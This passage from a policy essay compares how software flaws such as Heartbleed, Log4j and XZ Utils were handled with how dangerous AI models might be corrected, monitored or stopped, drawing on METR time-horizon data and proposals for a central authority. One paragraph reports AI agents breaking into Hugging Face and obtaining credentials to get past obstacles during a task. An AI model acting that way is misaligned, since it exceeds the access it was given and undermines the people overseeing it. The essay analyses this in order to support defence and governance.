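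A developer may not want to correct a dangerous model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a framework for responding when a released model turns out to be dangerous, with measures up to emergency shutdown. It lists harm to the company and coordination problems among the things that discourage such corrections. It also treats computing power as a point of oversight. This fits the record, since three or four hosting companies produced one of the largest drops in servers vulnerable to Heartbleed.

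Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or a hosted model once a thief has copied its parameters. Like old versions of Log4j, the copies keep working for years. They are worse in one way, because an operator with an old copy of Log4j had every reason to install the fix once he knew about it, while a criminal who downloaded a model to misuse it will keep the version that suits him. Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models only months behind the best hosted ones, so withdrawing a hosted model delays misuse for only a limited time.

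### Do the people who must act want to?

Nearly everyone in the software cases wanted the flaw gone. Operators delayed because they were busy, afraid of breaking something or unaware that they had the software. The CISA figures suggest that a deadline can overcome some of these delays, and Durumeric and colleagues found after Heartbleed that an email can too.

An AI developer may have much stronger reasons not to act than a website operator. An operator who patches loses perhaps an hour of service, whereas a developer who stops training a powerful model may lose its lead to a rival that carries on. Outsiders cannot prevent that loss by offering better information. The nearest case in the software record is XZ Utils, because Jia Tan, who controlled the project, wanted to cause harm. Freund succeeded by going to the distributions, which could drop the software without Tan's agreement. Few outsiders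 have that kind of power over an AI developer, apart from its cloud provider, its investors and the state.

### A threat that changes while people respond

A software flaw does not change while people repair it. Attackers find new ways to exploit it, but the Log4j flaw did not spread itself to new hosts or evade scanners. The XZ backdoor was designed to evade investigators, but Tan still had to fix it by hand when it caused errors.

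AI agents can adapt without a person directing each step. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to finish a task, and they obtained credentials to get past obstacles. If defenders close one route, such a system may try another. Whether defenders install the patch before attackers build an exploit is therefore a weaker measure of a good response than usual, because there may be no single patch that ends the problem.

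AI abilities are also growing fast. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025. The table compares that growth rate with intervals from the software cases. It assumes steady growth and is only an illustration.

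| Interval | Length | Growth in time horizon over that period |
|---|---|---|
| React2Shell, report to patch | 4 days | 1.03 times |
| Log4Shell, report to patch | 16 days | 1.1 times |
| Java4Shell, report to patch | 24 days | 1.2 times |
| The usual limit on keeping a flaw private | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| Time for half of the detected cases of KEV flaws to disappear | 174 days | 3 times |
| React2Shell, patch to the React2Keys thefts | About 11 months | Almost 9 times |

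A quick response in the software cases would also be quick by this standard, but the slow responses look much worse. If an organisation prepared for one spring's models at the pace at which operators normally fix known exploited flaws, it would face models with three times the time horizon by autumn. Toner's adaptation buffers have to fit into the same months.

A longer time horizon is not the same as more danger, and researchers dispute what METR's figures mean. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that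 METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

Naam (2026) raises a bigger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts. If he is right, the last column of the table overstates the growth in what AI can do outside tests. Criminals would face the same gap between benchmarks and real work, so defenders would have more time. But the threat would still grow while they prepared, unlike the flaw in Log4j.

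Faster AI helps defenders too, but in the 2026 cases it sped up the search for flaws far more than the repairs.

### What a central authority would add, and what it would risk

When one good observer is enough, as with XZ Utils, an authority adds little by searching for problems itself. But it can give outsiders access by requiring companies to admit inspectors and by protecting employees who talk to them, and the METR report and the OpenAI dispute both suggest that access is what outsiders lack most. An office that receives every report could also notice that four companies' models share a weakness. Giving an authority this information carries risks already seen in software. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret until somebody stole the exploit, and researchers outside China have reason to worry about what its government does with the reports it collects. Longpre and colleagues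 acknowledge that a central collection of AI flaws would attract attackers, and they designed their form to store nothing.

If each repair helps even when others don't make theirs, ordering repairs brings a moderate gain, as CISA's deadlines seem to have done for federal agencies. Similar rules might require AI companies to accept reports from outsiders, answer within a fixed time and share information about flaws that also affect their rivals. A badly designed rule would mostly waste staff time. Having no rule would also do limited damage, because careful companies could take these steps anyway.

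An authority is most useful in weakest-link problems, because persuasion will not stop a developer that has decided to carry on. A company may also be willing to stop if it knows that its rivals must stop too, and a law can give it that assurance where a mailing list cannot. Anderljung and Hazell's case for restrictions is strongest here, and the software record provides the least evidence against it. None of the main cases tested whether volunteers could make every actor comply, and the systems left unpatched suggest that they could not.

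But an authority that can stop AI projects can also stop the wrong ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on the spread of AI to escalate from voluntary tests to licences, limits on open-weight models and even restrictions on researchers' travel. They point out that the US government once investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, a technology that later became the basis of online banking and shopping. A commentary in Lawfare warns that an arbitrary licensing process with unknown standards might reward good relations with officials more than safe products. It also argues that a review tied to public release would miss some of the most serious future risks, which might come from models that companies use internally. The Hugging Face break-in supports that point, because it began with a test inside OpenAI.

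Toner's distinction helps narrow what an authority should attempt. Keeping AI of a given ability out of everyone's hands gets harder each year, because it takes less and less computing power. Watching the largest projects is more realistic, because training the most advanced models may take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and few organisations have that many. She considers export controls on chips useful for that purpose, but useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement. An authority that focused on the largest projects would have perhaps a dozen companies to inspect, compared with the hundreds of thousands of machines that remained vulnerable to Heartbleed.

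Even then, a national authority can command only the developers in its own country. Some strategists whom Toner criticises propose that rival states deter one another by being ready to sabotage any project that threatens the rest. That response would be distributed among governments, but it would carry a serious danger of war if one of them misjudged what another was building. Buterin's soft pause would avoid sabotage, but it would work only if every country with enough of the hardware took part.
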